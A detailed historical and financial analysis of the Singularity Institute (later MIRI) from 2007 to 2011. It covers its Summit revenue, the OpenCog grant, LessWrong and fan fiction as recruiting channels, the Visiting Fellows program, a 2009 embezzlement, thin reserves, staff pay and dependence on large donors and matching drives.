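The Summit began charging for tickets with its second conference, in 2007, although Reinhart wrote that it was free until 2008. Emerson's August 2007 invitation offered tickets for $50, which covered reserved seats for both days, two lunches and a reception. Reinhart's own figures also show the institute's first program revenue in 2007, and he traced all such income to the Summit. The third conference may have been the first for which the institute sought sponsorship as a regular source of income.

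Emerson chose the low price to attract a large audience, but it was too low to pay for the event. The institute reported a cost of $101,577 for the 2007 event, divided among several parts of its return, and would have had to sell 2,032 tickets at $50 to cover it. If 1,300 people had paid, the number who attended free the year before, tickets would have brought in $65,000, and sponsors or donors would have had to provide the other $36,600 or so. The cost was almost a third of the year's three largest gifts combined.

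Even with sponsors, the Summit still depended on people who funded the institute. The partners for 2008 included Clarium Capital and Cartmell Holdings, which appear to be the businesses of two of the three large donors of 2007. Any money they paid as sponsors would appear in the returns as program revenue rather than gifts, although it came from much the same people. A conference can therefore make an organization look less dependent on a few donors without reducing the risk that one of them will lose interest.

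Reinhart thought the Summit was worth its cost. He argued that it made strange ideas respectable, so experts could work on them with less fear of ridicule, and that people who met there might later give money or solve problems together. These benefits are plausible but hard to measure, and he acknowledged that most would appear only long after the event. Ticket income also kept pace with rising costs, and the Summit made a surplus from 2010. In its first three years, the stronger argument for the Summit was that it gave the institute a regular reason to approach scientists and rich people who would probably have ignored a request for a donation.

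### OpenCog

Under Emerson, the institute also returned to software. In 2007, it made Ben Goertzel its director of research. Goertzel ran Novamente, a company trying to build artificial general intelligence, and unlike Yudkowsky he had a doctorate. The institute had just added support for a wider research community in general AI to the purpose stated in its tax returns, and Goertzel already belonged to that community.

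The result was OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI software. The institute provided a grant, and Novamente donated a large body of code and designs it had developed between 2001 and 2007. OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project* dates the institute's funding to January 2008. By March, the developers were aiming to release a working framework in the second half of the year. Google paid for eleven students to write code for the project that summer. In October, publicity from the Summit helped bring about thirty people to a workshop at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View.

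OpenCog's first year was productive for a small grant. The project used another company's code, Google's money and an audience the institute had gathered for its conference. Compared with Flare, the programming language the institute had dropped by 2003, OpenCog had an experienced leader and existing code to build on.

OpenCog did not fit the institute's own 2004 rule of waiting for proof of safety. The project was supposed to lead to general AI, its code was public, and nobody had proved it safe. The institute may have thought OpenCog too far from success to be dangerous, but then it was paying for research that it did not expect to work. If it expected the project to work, it had set aside its most important safety rule.

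A third possible motive was credibility. People outside the institute later heard that it had brought in Goertzel because he was an established academic. A member of the institute wrote online that Goertzel had never drawn a salary there and had long opposed its ideas, and that Emerson had decided to fund his project. The same person complained that the institute tended to do whatever critics said would make it credible, then find that little changed. This account is partisan and was written after the two sides had separated. It understates Goertzel's position, since the institute had publicly called him its director of research, but it fits what happened next.

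After Emerson left in early 2009, the institute gave OpenCog less attention, and Goertzel stepped down as research director in 2010. That October, he published an essay rejecting the institute's central claim, that an advanced AI would probably be disastrous unless its designers had first proved it safe. He called this the institute's "Scary Idea". OpenCog continued without the institute's support and later had its own foundation.

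Divided direction was probably a more serious problem for the small institute than the money it spent on OpenCog. Timelines gives no figure for the grant, but Google and Novamente carried much of the burden, and the institute had no large team to dismiss when it withdrew. Goertzel was director of research, but his work at the institute was limited to OpenCog, and he did not direct the research for which it was best known. Yudkowsky continued separately with a different approach and a much darker view of the risks. A larger laboratory can support rival programs and compare them, but the institute had so few researchers that one grant could change what it appeared to stand for. It dropped the project soon after the manager who favored it left.

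Emerson's choice was also defensible. Nobody knew in 2008 how to build general AI, and the institute had spent seven years on theory without producing a program. Working with people who were writing code might have tested its ideas or brought it recruits. But that required Goertzel's and Yudkowsky's projects to influence each other, and there is little sign that they did.

### A deficit and a departure

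In 2008, for the only time between 2002 and 2009, the institute spent more than it received. Reinhart thought it was spending the unusually large surplus left over from 2007. That is a reasonable interpretation, since large donors had given in 2007 to finance an expansion and some of the bills arrived the following year.

The short tax return for 2008 has too little detail to show which costs caused the deficit. That year the institute funded OpenCog, started a summer program for interns, expanded a series of recorded interviews and held the San Jose Summit. Yudkowsky's base salary rose by 20 percent, but total pay for officers fell, as it had each year since its peak in 2006. Management salaries are therefore an unlikely cause. In 2009, the institute spent less than in 2008 while holding a larger Summit and starting a program for visiting fellows, so some of the 2008 spending must have been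 temporary or easy to cut.

The deficit was harmless because it followed a surplus. Much of the expansion was a conference, a grant and summer positions, which the institute could reduce without breaking long-term commitments. Hiring people in the expectation that the 2007 gifts would recur every year would have made the deficit dangerous. Whether or not Emerson planned this, it gave the institute some protection against its dependence on a few donors.

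Emerson left in early 2009, after almost five years. Timelines gives no reason. Publicity for the 2008 Summit listed him as its "curator", with an email address at the conference's website, which suggests that the Summit had become a large part of his job. The institute had relied on him for its fundraising, its best-known event and its connection with Goertzel, so donors could easily have left when Michael Vassar succeeded him.

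The donors mostly stayed after Emerson left. Thiel and later his foundation continued to support the organization until 2015, and MIRI lists the Thiel Foundation among contributors of at least $500,000. Zahra and Cartmell helped provide matching funds for *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), more than two years after Emerson's departure. Emerson had said in 2006 that Thiel came partly for the institute's objectives and Yudkowsky's work, and the institute still had both when Emerson left.

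## How online writing brought in staff and donors, 2006 to 2011

While Emerson ran the office and the conferences, Yudkowsky spent much of his time writing essays about how to think. He had wanted to write a book on the subject since 2003, hoping it would attract the exceptional programmers the institute could not find. Instead, the essays became a website with its own community. From 2009, many members of that community visited the institute, which hired some of them. Many of its later donors also came from the community.

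### Why Yudkowsky wrote about reasoning

Yudkowsky had tried for years to interest people in Friendly AI and found few who would work on it. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, an essay for LessWrong, he recalled that "after years of bogging down" he set about creating rationalists. He used the word for people who study common errors of judgment and try to avoid them.

Yudkowsky thought the case for the institute rested on ideas that most people had never heard of. Psychologists have found, for instance, that people offer about as much money to save two thousand birds as to save two hundred thousand, a tendency called scope insensitivity. A donor who thinks this way has little reason to prefer a charity concerned with the whole human species to one that treats sick kittens. He decided to explain the basics first and return to AI when he had readers who could follow the argument.

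One weakness of the plan was that readers who learned from Yudkowsky how to judge an argument would judge his project by his own standards, so their agreement was weaker evidence for it than agreement from strangers. But he drew much of his material from experimental psychology and other people's work, and readers could use it to argue against him, as some did.

In 2003 he had already published a tutorial on Bayesian reasoning, the mathematics of revising a belief when new evidence arrives, and by 2006 he had written two more essays on rationality. Timelines quotes a note on the tutorial's web page that asks readers who found his work useful to consider donating. The note uses the institute's later name, MIRI, but the original request may be older.

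### Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Harry Potter

The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky became one of its main writers. Over roughly two years he posted hundreds of essays there on probability, self-deception, the misuse of words and eventually AI. He arranged them in series, and readers came to call the collection the Sequences.

The institute also gained a capable critic through the blog. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a series of posts about whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world, which Hanson doubted. Yudkowsky later treated this debate as the first attempt at informed criticism of the institute, which was founded in 2000.

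In February 2009, Yudkowsky started LessWrong and stocked it with his old posts. Members could publish their own essays, and readers voted posts and comments up or down. In *Go Forth and Create the Art!*, written that April as he finished the Sequences, he said that every community he had previously tried to build had decayed as soon as he withdrew a little of his attention. He hoped the voting would prevent this on LessWrong, because he had "certain other things" to do.

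One reader told him that he expected too much of his audience, since most of them were programmers looking for something to read when they should have been working. The description was modest, but programmers were exactly the people the institute wanted.

LessWrong did not promote the institute heavily. Yudkowsky argued in his essay on common causes that atheists, campaigners for legal marijuana and supporters of the institute would all gain if more people reasoned well. He therefore wanted each group to help spread rationality, keep quiet about its own cause in general discussion and accept that many of the people it trained would go elsewhere. He credited part of the thinking to someone who was "taking over as the president of a certain organization", evidently Vassar, who had noticed that the organization had little success telling people that supporting it was the best thing they could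 do. The X Prize Foundation, which offers prizes for inventions, did much better by telling rich people about a cool thing they could do.

The least overt form of promotion was a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky published free online in installments from 28 February 2010 to March 2015. In this retelling, Harry knows a good deal of science before he reaches the school of magic. The story introduced ideas about probability to readers who would never have opened an essay on the subject, and some of them looked for the source of those ideas.

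LessWrong's 2011 reader survey received 1,090 responses, more than six times as many as a similar survey two years earlier. According to *2011 Survey Results*, 302 of the respondents (27.7 percent) had been reading since the days of Overcoming Bias. Another 259 had found the site through other blogs, 196 through the Harry Potter story, 121 through friends and 96 through search engines. The story had brought in 18 percent of the respondents less than two years after its first chapter appeared, though the survey could count only people who were still around and willing to fill it in.

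Only about 23 percent of them had finished nearly all the Sequences, while 89 people had never looked at them and another 234 had only glanced. By then people came to LessWrong to talk as well as to read Yudkowsky.

### From reader to donor

The best evidence about donors comes from slightly after this period. For MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), staff asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came into contact with the organization. Of the roughly 35 who answered, 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong and four named his Harry Potter story, so about seven in ten first came to the organization through his writing.

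The story seems to have been better at attracting readers than large donors, but there were so few respondents that two more naming it would have brought its share of donors close to its share of readers. The categories also overlap, since a person who read the story, moved on to LessWrong and then noticed the institute could have given either answer.

The survey counted people rather than dollars. Thiel, the institute's most important early donor, gave $250,000 in the fundraising year that began in March 2013. He had made his first gift months before Overcoming Bias existed, so the essays did not bring him in, but they did attract people who could give several thousand dollars. The institute had badly lacked such donors in 2004, when Edwin Evans was almost the only one.

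MIRI found it very difficult to win gifts from people without long exposure to rationality, effective altruism (the movement to do the most good with a given amount of money) or the risks of AI. So it decided to steer most new contacts toward those communities and not to press them for money straight away. This was very slow by the standards of an ordinary charity, but it suited an organization whose case took hundreds of essays to explain.

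In MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014), an anonymous donor explained how they came to support the organization. LessWrong first persuaded them that Friendly AI was a more pressing problem than the causes they already cared about. They then read the organization's papers and blog and checked some facts, but mostly as a precaution, because they had already decided to give. MIRI chose the story and had good reason to like it, although the order of events makes it slightly awkward publicity.

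Reinhart wrote in *SIAI* that he first thought of supporting the institute after reading about its visitor programs and rationality camp. He hoped it might train someone who would go on to solve an important problem. When he looked into it further, people at the institute told him that 2010 looked like its best year so far, both in the amount given and in the number of donors. The timing fits the growth of LessWrong, but the institute also had a bigger conference that year and a new matching drive in December, so the increase can't all be credited to the blog.

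### The Visiting Fellows

In June 2009, the institute began inviting readers to visit for a week to three months through its Visiting Fellows program, which covered flights, housing and food. In return, fellows worked on whatever seemed useful, and the institute had time to assess them as possible employees.

Anna Salamon, one of the institute's researchers, handled applications. The call for the summer of 2010, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, asked for people who won math competitions, had worked in start-ups, knew how to build a community or had some other strong talent. Applicants needed only to email a résumé and a few sentences. The call encouraged people not to be intimidated, and readers replied "email sent" in the comments and upvoted each other's replies.

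According to Timelines, the institute's report on 2009 called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said, without giving a number, that many fellows had discovered the organization there. LessWrong was four months old when the fellows program began, so some of the first fellows had probably been reading Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias.

The fellows did many kinds of work. One who stayed for a month taught a colleague to program in C, helped with an application for a government science grant, proofread, prepared for the Summit and drafted a philosophy paper. Several people wrote conference papers in the first year. By early 2011 the fellows were trying to build models of Friendly AI and thinking about why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations. Others wrote for LessWrong, and their posts attracted more readers. One former fellow remembered that people in the house treated a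 good post as real work.

A short, unpaid stay could quickly lead to a job, as Muehlhauser's did in 2011. Three other people who had been loosely involved with the institute also joined its staff.

| Person | First recorded involvement | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Carl Shulman | Played the guard in one of Yudkowsky's AI-box games, August 2005 | Researcher presenting the institute's ideas to academics by February 2011 |
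| Peter de Blanc | Visiting fellow, 2009 | Research fellow by February 2011 |
| Amy Willey | Intern, September 2009 | Chief compliance officer that December; chief operating officer from April 2010 |

The institute could find people online well before LessWrong, as it did with Shulman. Through the newer program it found more of them, and both sides could try the arrangement before anyone signed a contract. This mattered because the institute could not outbid software companies, and its ideas would have put off most applicants at an ordinary interview. The program was less effective at bringing in people who disagreed with the institute, because few of them would spend a summer in its house.

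#### Did the program pay for itself?

Jasen Murray, who ran the program, said in the February 2011 interview with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell that it cost about $15,000 a month. Everyone received room and board, and Murray, de Blanc and another researcher, Steve Rayhawk, also received $1,500 a month each. The three stipends came to $4,500 a month, which left around $10,500 for rent, food and everything else.

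At that rate, a full year cost $180,000, more than a third of the roughly $500,000 the institute said it spent annually. The staff said the program had nonetheless "almost paid for itself" in donations.

They gave no figures, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's income. Its 2010 tax return implies gifts of about $760,000. Thiel had given $250,000 over the previous year, which leaves around $510,000 from everyone else. To cover a year at the 2011 rate, fellows and the people they influenced would have had to give about 35 percent of that. A few well-paid programmers or one rich visitor could have given that much, but most fellows were students or people between jobs who relied on the institute for food.

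The claim is more plausible if the program was cheaper at first, or if the staff were counting donors who never stayed at the house. Reinhart was one outsider who first became interested through the program. Another former fellow said he planned to succeed in a field he enjoyed and give some of his earnings to reducing threats to human survival, but any such gifts would come years later. Karnofsky and the staff had agreed to treat the interview's financial figures as rough estimates. On this evidence, the program recovered some of its cost through donations, but nobody outside the institute can say how much. The program's role in recruiting staff is better documented.

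### The 2011 camp

The fellowships in their original form ended in March 2011. The institute replaced them with a Rationality Boot Camp, which ran from early June to mid-August, and also held a much shorter minicamp. Fellows had come to help with the institute's work, while campers came to improve their own thinking, which was closer to what most LessWrong readers wanted.

In its fundraising appeal that summer, the institute listed the minicamp among its achievements and called it "wildly successful". A LessWrong commenter asked how anyone would know if the minicamp had failed. He had seen only the institute's own claim and some participants' accounts of how they felt, and he worried that people would come to accept the claim as fact. His complaint was fair, because people who have just enjoyed a week among friends are poor judges of whether they reason better, and the institute was using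 their answers to raise money.

Murray resigned at the end of the summer, as Muehlhauser told LessWrong readers in December. The training continued and later moved to a separate charity, the Center for Applied Rationality.

### What the writing cost

The largest drawback of the online writing was the research time it took. Yudkowsky was the institute's main technical researcher, and for more than four years he did relatively little technical research. After finishing the Sequences and promising to turn to other things, he began a long novel and then worked on turning the essays into books. In 2011 he still planned to finish a book and spend at least a year studying mathematics before returning full-time to the theory of self-improving AI.

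That November, a supporter described the problem in a LessWrong discussion of the institute's rigor, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor...*. The supporter wrote that Yudkowsky had done a disproportionate share of the technical work, with some help from the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff, and that the blogs and the book had kept him very busy for several years. The supporter added that Yudkowsky had written them partly to recruit a larger team. That defense is reasonable if the team then does more than he could have done alone. By the end of 2011, he had attracted thousands of readers and a few researchers, but the institute had not yet assembled the Friendly AI team he had started writing to recruit.

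Four more years of solitary research would not obviously have been a better use of Yudkowsky's time than writing the essays. He had already disowned much of his early theory and might have produced another design that he later abandoned. Without the essays, the institute would also have had far fewer people to ask for money.

The community could also be hard for outsiders to enter. People at the fellows' house expected visitors to have read most of the Sequences. Dozens of comments on the 2010 call for applicants were part of a running joke with a user named Clippy, who pretended to be an AI that cared only about making paperclips. Regular readers recognized a stock example of a machine with harmless-sounding goals and no concern for people, but a professor who followed a link to the page might have wondered what sort of institute this was.

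#### The charge of cultishness

Some outsiders used the word "cult". People searched for "less wrong cult" and "singularity institute cult" often enough that a member of Less Wrong asked others whether the site had seemed like one to them at first. He thought nobody was making the charge seriously, but that newcomers did get that impression. The science fiction writer Greg Egan had already included a version of the institute in his 2010 novel *Zendegi*, calling it the "Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project". The novel also had a website called Overpowering Falsehood.

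It is easy to see why the institute struck some people as a cult. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was self-taught, had written a long body of work that followers were expected to know. He warned that humanity might die out, and the institute, which employed him, asked for money to prevent it. It also paid for a house where young people lived together. One critic on LessWrong added that, like many cults, the institute moved money from ordinary supporters to its senior people and spent little on anyone else.

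The point about money is the weakest of these. Research charities generally spend most of their income on researchers, and officers' pay at the institute had been falling while donations grew. The other points are harder to answer, but members gave several replies. Visitors to the fellows' house reported a lot of open disagreement, which people tried to settle by argument rather than by appeal to an official line. Most LessWrong members had not signed up to have their bodies frozen after death, although Yudkowsky strongly recommended it. Readers later voted Karnofsky's long criticism of the institute to the top of the site, which would be unlikely in a group that punished dissent.

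Yudkowsky had seen the danger himself, and in his farewell to the Sequences he told readers not to get all their rationality from one author, saying that only cults draw their strength from a single person. Other members tried to write rules against it. In *An Outside View on Less Wrong's Advice*, one proposed that people stop boasting about how successful rationalists would be, or crediting rationality for their own victories without doing the math. He pointed out that groups that promise to make members smarter, richer and more attractive tend to make claims that are hard to disprove.

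In a later Asterisk article, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, several people said that the Sequences supply the raw material for a cult, because they imply that readers can learn an art of thinking, solve their problems and join a small elite shaping the future. But the article also notes that Yudkowsky showed little interest in leading a cult and stayed away from the group houses. A former fellow said at the time that Yudkowsky had no part in the program and probably did not know the fellow was there.

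LessWrong readers could stop reading at any time, and nearly all of them could go on reading for years without giving anything. The institute therefore had to keep persuading the few who did give, whereas a cult leader can demand money from followers who find it hard to leave. It did this through a community that it had started but did not fully control.

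## Theft, thin reserves and matching drives, 2009 to 2011

In 2009, as LessWrong was beginning to bring in supporters, the institute discovered that someone had been stealing its money. It reported a loss of $118,803 on its tax return for the year. That was almost 19 percent of its 2009 gross receipts, which Amy Willey later put at $631,794 in an email to Karnofsky, and would have paid for nearly five years of Yudkowsky's original fellowship.

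Willey, who had arrived as an intern in September 2009, discovered the theft that November. The institute made her chief compliance officer in December and chief operating officer in April 2010. Timelines gives the discovery as part of the reason for the first promotion. Willey supplied that explanation long afterward, in 2022, but the timing supports it. Few charities with a handful of staff have a compliance officer, and the institute created the job within weeks of discovering the theft.

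Willey, an intern, noticed the theft after only about two months, though the managers had missed it. Either it was easy to see for anyone who checked the accounts, or Willey was unusually good at checking them. Muehlhauser, who was not there at the time, later blamed the institute for monitoring its funds too little.

### Who took the money, and how much

Accounts of the theft differ. The institute attributed it to "a contractor" on its tax return. A local newspaper's police column from December 2009 lists one arrest, on charges of embezzlement, larceny and conspiracy, and a loss of $51,000. In July 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that two former employees had stolen $118,000.

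Most of this can be reconciled. A conspiracy involves at least two people, so the contractor was probably one of a pair, and Muehlhauser may have used "employees" loosely for anyone who had worked at the institute. The police figure dates from about a month after the discovery, before the institute had much time to go through its records. It may also cover only what police thought the arrested person had taken, in which case someone else would have taken about $68,000. The figure on the return is the most reliable, because the institute worked it out later and reported it to the IRS. Muehlhauser's $118,000 is the same number rounded down.

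He also once dated the theft to 2010. That must be a slip, since Willey had already found it by then.

The institute recovered very little at first, so from 2009 to 2011 it had to manage as if the money were gone. In 2012 it won stipulated judgments (court orders whose terms both sides have accepted) against both people for the full amounts. But by that July, more than two and a half years after the discovery, it had received only "several thousand dollars", according to a statement by Muehlhauser quoted in Timelines. Even $9,000 would have been less than 8 percent of the loss.

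### New controls and a new board

The contractor's job had required access to the institute's accounts, and apparently nobody else was checking the transactions. By the spring of 2011, only the president and the chief operating officer could move money. Board members could view the bank accounts online at any time, and they reviewed the transactions at their monthly meetings. A commenter under *SIAI*, Reinhart's study of the tax returns, described these arrangements and added that the institute had pressed criminal charges to deter others.

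The important change was to separate spending money from checking how it was spent. Willey, the chief operating officer, had begun as the compliance officer and now did some of both, so it mattered even more that a second person checked. The new controls were cheap, and a charity this size could keep them up without hiring anyone. They still fell short of an outside audit, which critics demanded in 2012.

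The board's membership also changed, and by 2011 recent major donors held a majority. Large donors have good reason to read bank statements carefully, but the arrangement tied the institute more closely to a few rich supporters, who could now dismiss its managers as well as stop donating.

#### Whether to tell the donors

The institute could probably have kept the theft secret. In a comment on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser's July 2012 answer to Karnofsky's criticism, one supporter described another charity that had kept a larger theft secret. That charity expected donors to punish it for the loss and give it no credit for honesty.

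Someone who had evidently taken part in the board's discussion replied that the directors had expected the same reaction and disclosed the theft anyway. They did not want to keep a secret that others could expose, and they thought they owed donors the truth. The writer had also read that people who embezzle from charities typically steal from several before one reports the crime, so staying silent would have passed the problem on to another charity.

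Supporters disagreed about how much the theft should count against the institute. One critic commenting on Reinhart's post called it "totally embarrassing" that an organization devoted to protecting humanity had failed to protect itself from an ordinary danger. He added that the institute also promoted a way of thinking meant to help with everyday problems. Another worried that someone who could steal money might as easily steal dangerous code. Others replied that Yudkowsky's technical work was separate from the rest of the institute, and that he was more often accused of too much secrecy than too little.

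The first criticism is stronger than the second, because in 2009 the institute had no dangerous code to steal but did hold donors' money. Although the institute studied errors of judgment, nobody there had checked the bank statements. Supervising a bank account is among the simplest things donors can expect of a charity.

Donors did not leave in large numbers. The 2009 return lists gifts of $432,139, and in 2010 gifts rose by 75 percent to $756,002. Peter Thiel gave $250,000 of that. Without his gift, the total would have been about $506,000, still 17 percent more than all gifts in 2009. Vassar had emailed supporters about the theft in December 2009, so at least some of them knew about it when they gave in 2010. Some donors may still have stayed away, but the annual totals don't show how many.

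### How thin the reserves were

The theft came when the institute had little money to spare. According to ProPublica, it ended 2010 with net assets of $439,831 after a surplus of $270,229, so it had about $169,600 at the end of 2009. That was enough for 3.2 months at its 2010 rate of spending. With the stolen money, it would have had about $288,400, or enough for 5.4 months.

Two checks support the estimate. The same subtraction is exact to the dollar between 2010 and 2011, though it is off by $2,000 the following year, so small adjustments can occur. The estimate also fits Reinhart's findings from the 2009 return. He wrote that the institute's assets could not have covered a year's operations and that the theft had left its balance lower than its income and spending implied.

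The institute could show a surplus in 2009 despite the large theft because it recorded the loss as a separate reduction in its assets, not as an ordinary expense. Its assets would have grown that year without the theft but did not, so the surplus was at most the $118,803 stolen. Spending must therefore have been at least about $513,000.

| Year | Income | Gifts | Summit income | Spending | Net assets at year-end | Months of reserve |
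|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $631,794 | $432,139 | $194,686 | $513,000 or more (inferred) | $169,600 (inferred) | 3.2 |
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $644,669 | $439,831 | 5.5 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $955,744 | $430,443 | 3.9 |

Gifts and Summit income account for all but about $5,000 of the institute's 2009 receipts. Reinhart found that the institute's other income tended to include commissions from Amazon, which could easily make up the difference.

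The institute more than doubled its net assets in 2010, ending the year with enough to cover about eight months at that year's rate of spending. But it spent 48 percent more in 2011, so the same money covered only five and a half months. Reinhart had suggested building up a full year's reserve. The institute never came close in this period, partly because its spending grew whenever its income did.

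In February 2011, the institute's staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for substantially more funding. They wanted a slight surplus for conferences or to hire "great people" they might meet, and they were thinking about better living and working space. Spending nevertheless rose by $311,075 that year, apparently because the institute expanded in several areas. Officers' pay accounted for $92,347 of the increase and other salaries for $27,083. If the Summit's costs grew as fast as its income, it accounted for another $123,000.

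The institute ran a deficit of $9,388 that year, which was too small to matter by itself. It was more worrying that gifts had fallen by 12 percent while spending rose by almost half. The Summit's additional income was larger than the fall in gifts, but the conference also cost money to run.

### Low pay

The institute could survive on a few months' reserve partly because it paid its people little. At the February 2011 interview, the staff listed four full-time salaries totaling about $226,000: about $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for Vassar, $50,000 for Willey and $36,000 for the researcher Anna Salamon. Three people connected with the fellows program lived on room, board and a small monthly stipend.

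The San Francisco Bay Area was one of the most expensive places in the country to live on such salaries. A commenter on *SIAI* said that programmer friends who had moved there advised against taking a job for less than $90,000, because it would feel like subsistence. That anecdote is about programmers, and Willey and Salamon did other work. As a rough yardstick, though, paying all four staff $90,000 would have cost the institute another $134,000 a year, so they were in effect donating more each year than it had lost to the theft.

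With that added to its 2010 spending, the institute's reserve at the start of the year would have lasted 2.6 months instead of 3.2, and its surplus for the year would have been about half as large.

Yudkowsky's pay only slightly surprised Reinhart, who thought Yudkowsky could earn considerably more as a software developer. Another reader doubted this, having seen no evidence that Yudkowsky was an exceptional programmer. Yudkowsky defended his pay by writing that the institute's mission depended on his work, and that a smaller income would force him to spend time and energy on getting by.

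His argument is reasonable for any employee whose time is scarce, but it depends on the donor already believing that his work is vital. A skeptic would have asked what the institute could get from someone else for $80,000. Its supporters had little reason to ask, because they thought nobody else was doing the work.

Reinhart suggested moving somewhere cheaper, but the institute had gone to California to be near donors, collaborators and the Summit's audience, and flights would have reduced the savings. Reinhart also worried about the cost of hiring first-rate programmers and academics. Low salaries had worked with people already committed to the cause, but there were few of them, and some able researchers with children or debts could not have accepted $36,000 however much they cared about Friendly AI.

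The staff knew their budget was only enough for preparation. They told Karnofsky that a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year once they had the right team and theory. One year of that would have cost several times the institute's total savings.

Officers' pay rose 46 percent, from $201,200 in 2010 to $293,547 in 2011. These totals combine everyone who counted as an officer, so they cannot be used to check Yudkowsky's account of the payroll error. Even after the increase, the institute spent only about a third of its budget on all salaries combined.

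### What the Summit earned

The Singularity Summit was the institute's only large source of income apart from gifts. It brought in $194,686 in 2009, $158,891 in 2010 and $282,134 in 2011, assuming that program revenue still came almost entirely from the conference. Its share of total income was 31 percent in 2009, 17 percent in 2010 and 30 percent in 2011.

The drop in 2010 is surprising, because Reinhart had heard that that year's Summit was the largest so far. Location may explain it. The 2009 and 2011 Summits, both in New York, earned more than the 2010 Summit in San Francisco. Three conferences are too few to prove anything, but New York had not hosted a Summit before 2009, while the Bay Area had already hosted three.

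Reinhart wrote that the Summit made a surplus for the first time in 2010. The institute had taken in about $36,000 less than in 2009, so if he was right, it must have cut its costs by more than that. A commenter said the organizers served food and coffee at a nearby restaurant, Boudin, because the hotel's catering cost more. Holding the event close to home presumably saved on travel as well. Willey, who had caught the theft, was executive producer of the Summits from 2010 to 2012.

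The surplus was small. In February 2011 the staff described the Summit as only "slightly" revenue-positive. Reinhart had not yet seen the 2010 return when he called the surplus a significant achievement, so his information probably came from the same staff. A margin of 10 percent would have left about $16,000, roughly one month's cost of the fellows program.

The staff told Karnofsky that the institute spent around $500,000 a year in total, but the 2010 return shows $644,669. They had mentioned the Summit just before giving the estimate and seem to have left it out because it paid for itself. Since the Summit's margin was thin, its income of $158,891 roughly matches its cost. Subtracting that from total spending leaves about $486,000, or slightly more if the conference cost less than it earned, so the staff knew fairly well what they were spending.

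The Summit also made the institute look less dependent on donors than it was. In 2011, 30 percent of its income came from the conference, but most of that money was probably spent on the event's venues, travel and food. Salaries and research still depended on gifts. The Summit did, however, provide an audience of possible donors at almost no net cost.

### How much depended on Thiel

In the same interview, the staff said the institute had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, $250,000 of it from Thiel. That would put his share between 36 and 50 percent.

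The tax return suggests a lower figure. Gifts in 2010 came to $756,002, so $250,000 was 33 percent of gifts and 27 percent of all income. The staff were looking back from February 2011, so their period doesn't exactly match the calendar year, but it included most of a fundraising drive that ran into January, so its total should have been higher. The staff had probably underestimated the total. Willey wrote to Karnofsky afterward that receipts for 2010 would exceed those for 2009 and that she could think of further large donations.

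If some of Thiel's $250,000 arrived in January or February 2011, he gave less than a third of the 2010 gifts. Either way, the institute depended on him less than its staff believed.

Without his $250,000, the institute's income in 2010 would have been about $665,000, still some $20,000 more than it spent. Losing the same amount in 2011 would have turned a trivial deficit into one of about $259,000 and cut the reserve to around $180,000, little more than two months' spending at that year's rate. The institute would then have had to shrink quickly, although programs such as the fellowships and camps were easier to end than permanent jobs.

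Other rich donors had meanwhile become important. The staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the internet calling company Skype, as their two most impressive supporters. Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas. He found none and became a donor. He was unusual in having the time and contacts to test the arguments before giving money. His test was limited, however, because people who thought the ideas absurd might not have bothered to prepare a rebuttal.

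### Three fundraising drives

Tallinn and Edwin Evans, who had been giving since at least 2004, backed the first of three drives in a little over a year. They promised to match donations to the institute from 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011, up to a total of $125,000. Americans could give before New Year and claim the deduction on their 2010 taxes, or give shortly after. Because the drive ran across two years, its proceeds were split between two of the institute's tax returns, as with Thiel's drive five years earlier.

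The second drive offered another $125,000 in the summer of 2011. This time a group of backers, including the earlier donors Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell, provided the matching funds. Relying on several people made the match safer, since one could drop out without ending the campaign. The third drive, a $100,000 fundraiser at the end of 2011, went slowly. By 28 December, LessWrong carried a post titled "Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far".

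Matching offers can mislead donors. Someone who gives $100 to a matching drive may believe that the gift brings the institute another $100. This is true only if the backers would otherwise have kept their money. Tallinn and Evans were committed supporters and would probably have given much of their $125,000 anyway. If so, a $100 gift brought the institute closer to $100 than to $200 in extra money.

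The annual totals give little evidence that the drives persuaded people to give more, or to give at all. The 2011 return should include the last twenty days of the first drive, the whole of the second and at least part of the third, yet gifts that year were $91,791 lower than in 2010. A fully matched summer drive would have supplied $250,000, or 38 percent of all gifts in 2011, leaving only about $414,000 from everything else. Donors may have saved their gifts for the drives and given less at other times.

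That comparison is crude, because a single large gift in 2010 could account for the whole difference, and gifts might have fallen further in 2011 without the drives. To measure the drives' effect properly, the institute would have needed to offer a match to only some supporters and compare what the two groups gave.

Even if the drives mostly changed when people gave, they helped an organization with so little in reserve. Money that arrived in January could pay salaries in the spring, while the same gift in November might have come too late to prevent a cut. With a deadline, the managers also knew early in the year roughly how much they could spend. Public totals let donors see that others were giving, which Reinhart thought important. He urged supporters to post on LessWrong about their gifts and to let the institute publish their names, so that nobody would feel they were acting alone.

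Small donations could not have replaced the large backers. In the spring of 2011, Louie Helm of the institute asked LessWrong readers to help with its Facebook fundraising page, which had raised $9,606.01 in total. The page soon passed $10,000, enough to pay Yudkowsky for about six weeks. It ranked around 350th among the causes on the site, so most charities there were raising even less.

The slow start in December 2011 was a warning because Americans usually give most at that time of year. The missing $80,000 equaled Yudkowsky's annual salary. The institute had already asked the same community for money in its summer drive, and Muehlhauser, executive director for about a month, had inherited a budget almost 50 percent larger than the previous year's.

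## GiveWell's criticism and the change of management, 2011 to 2012

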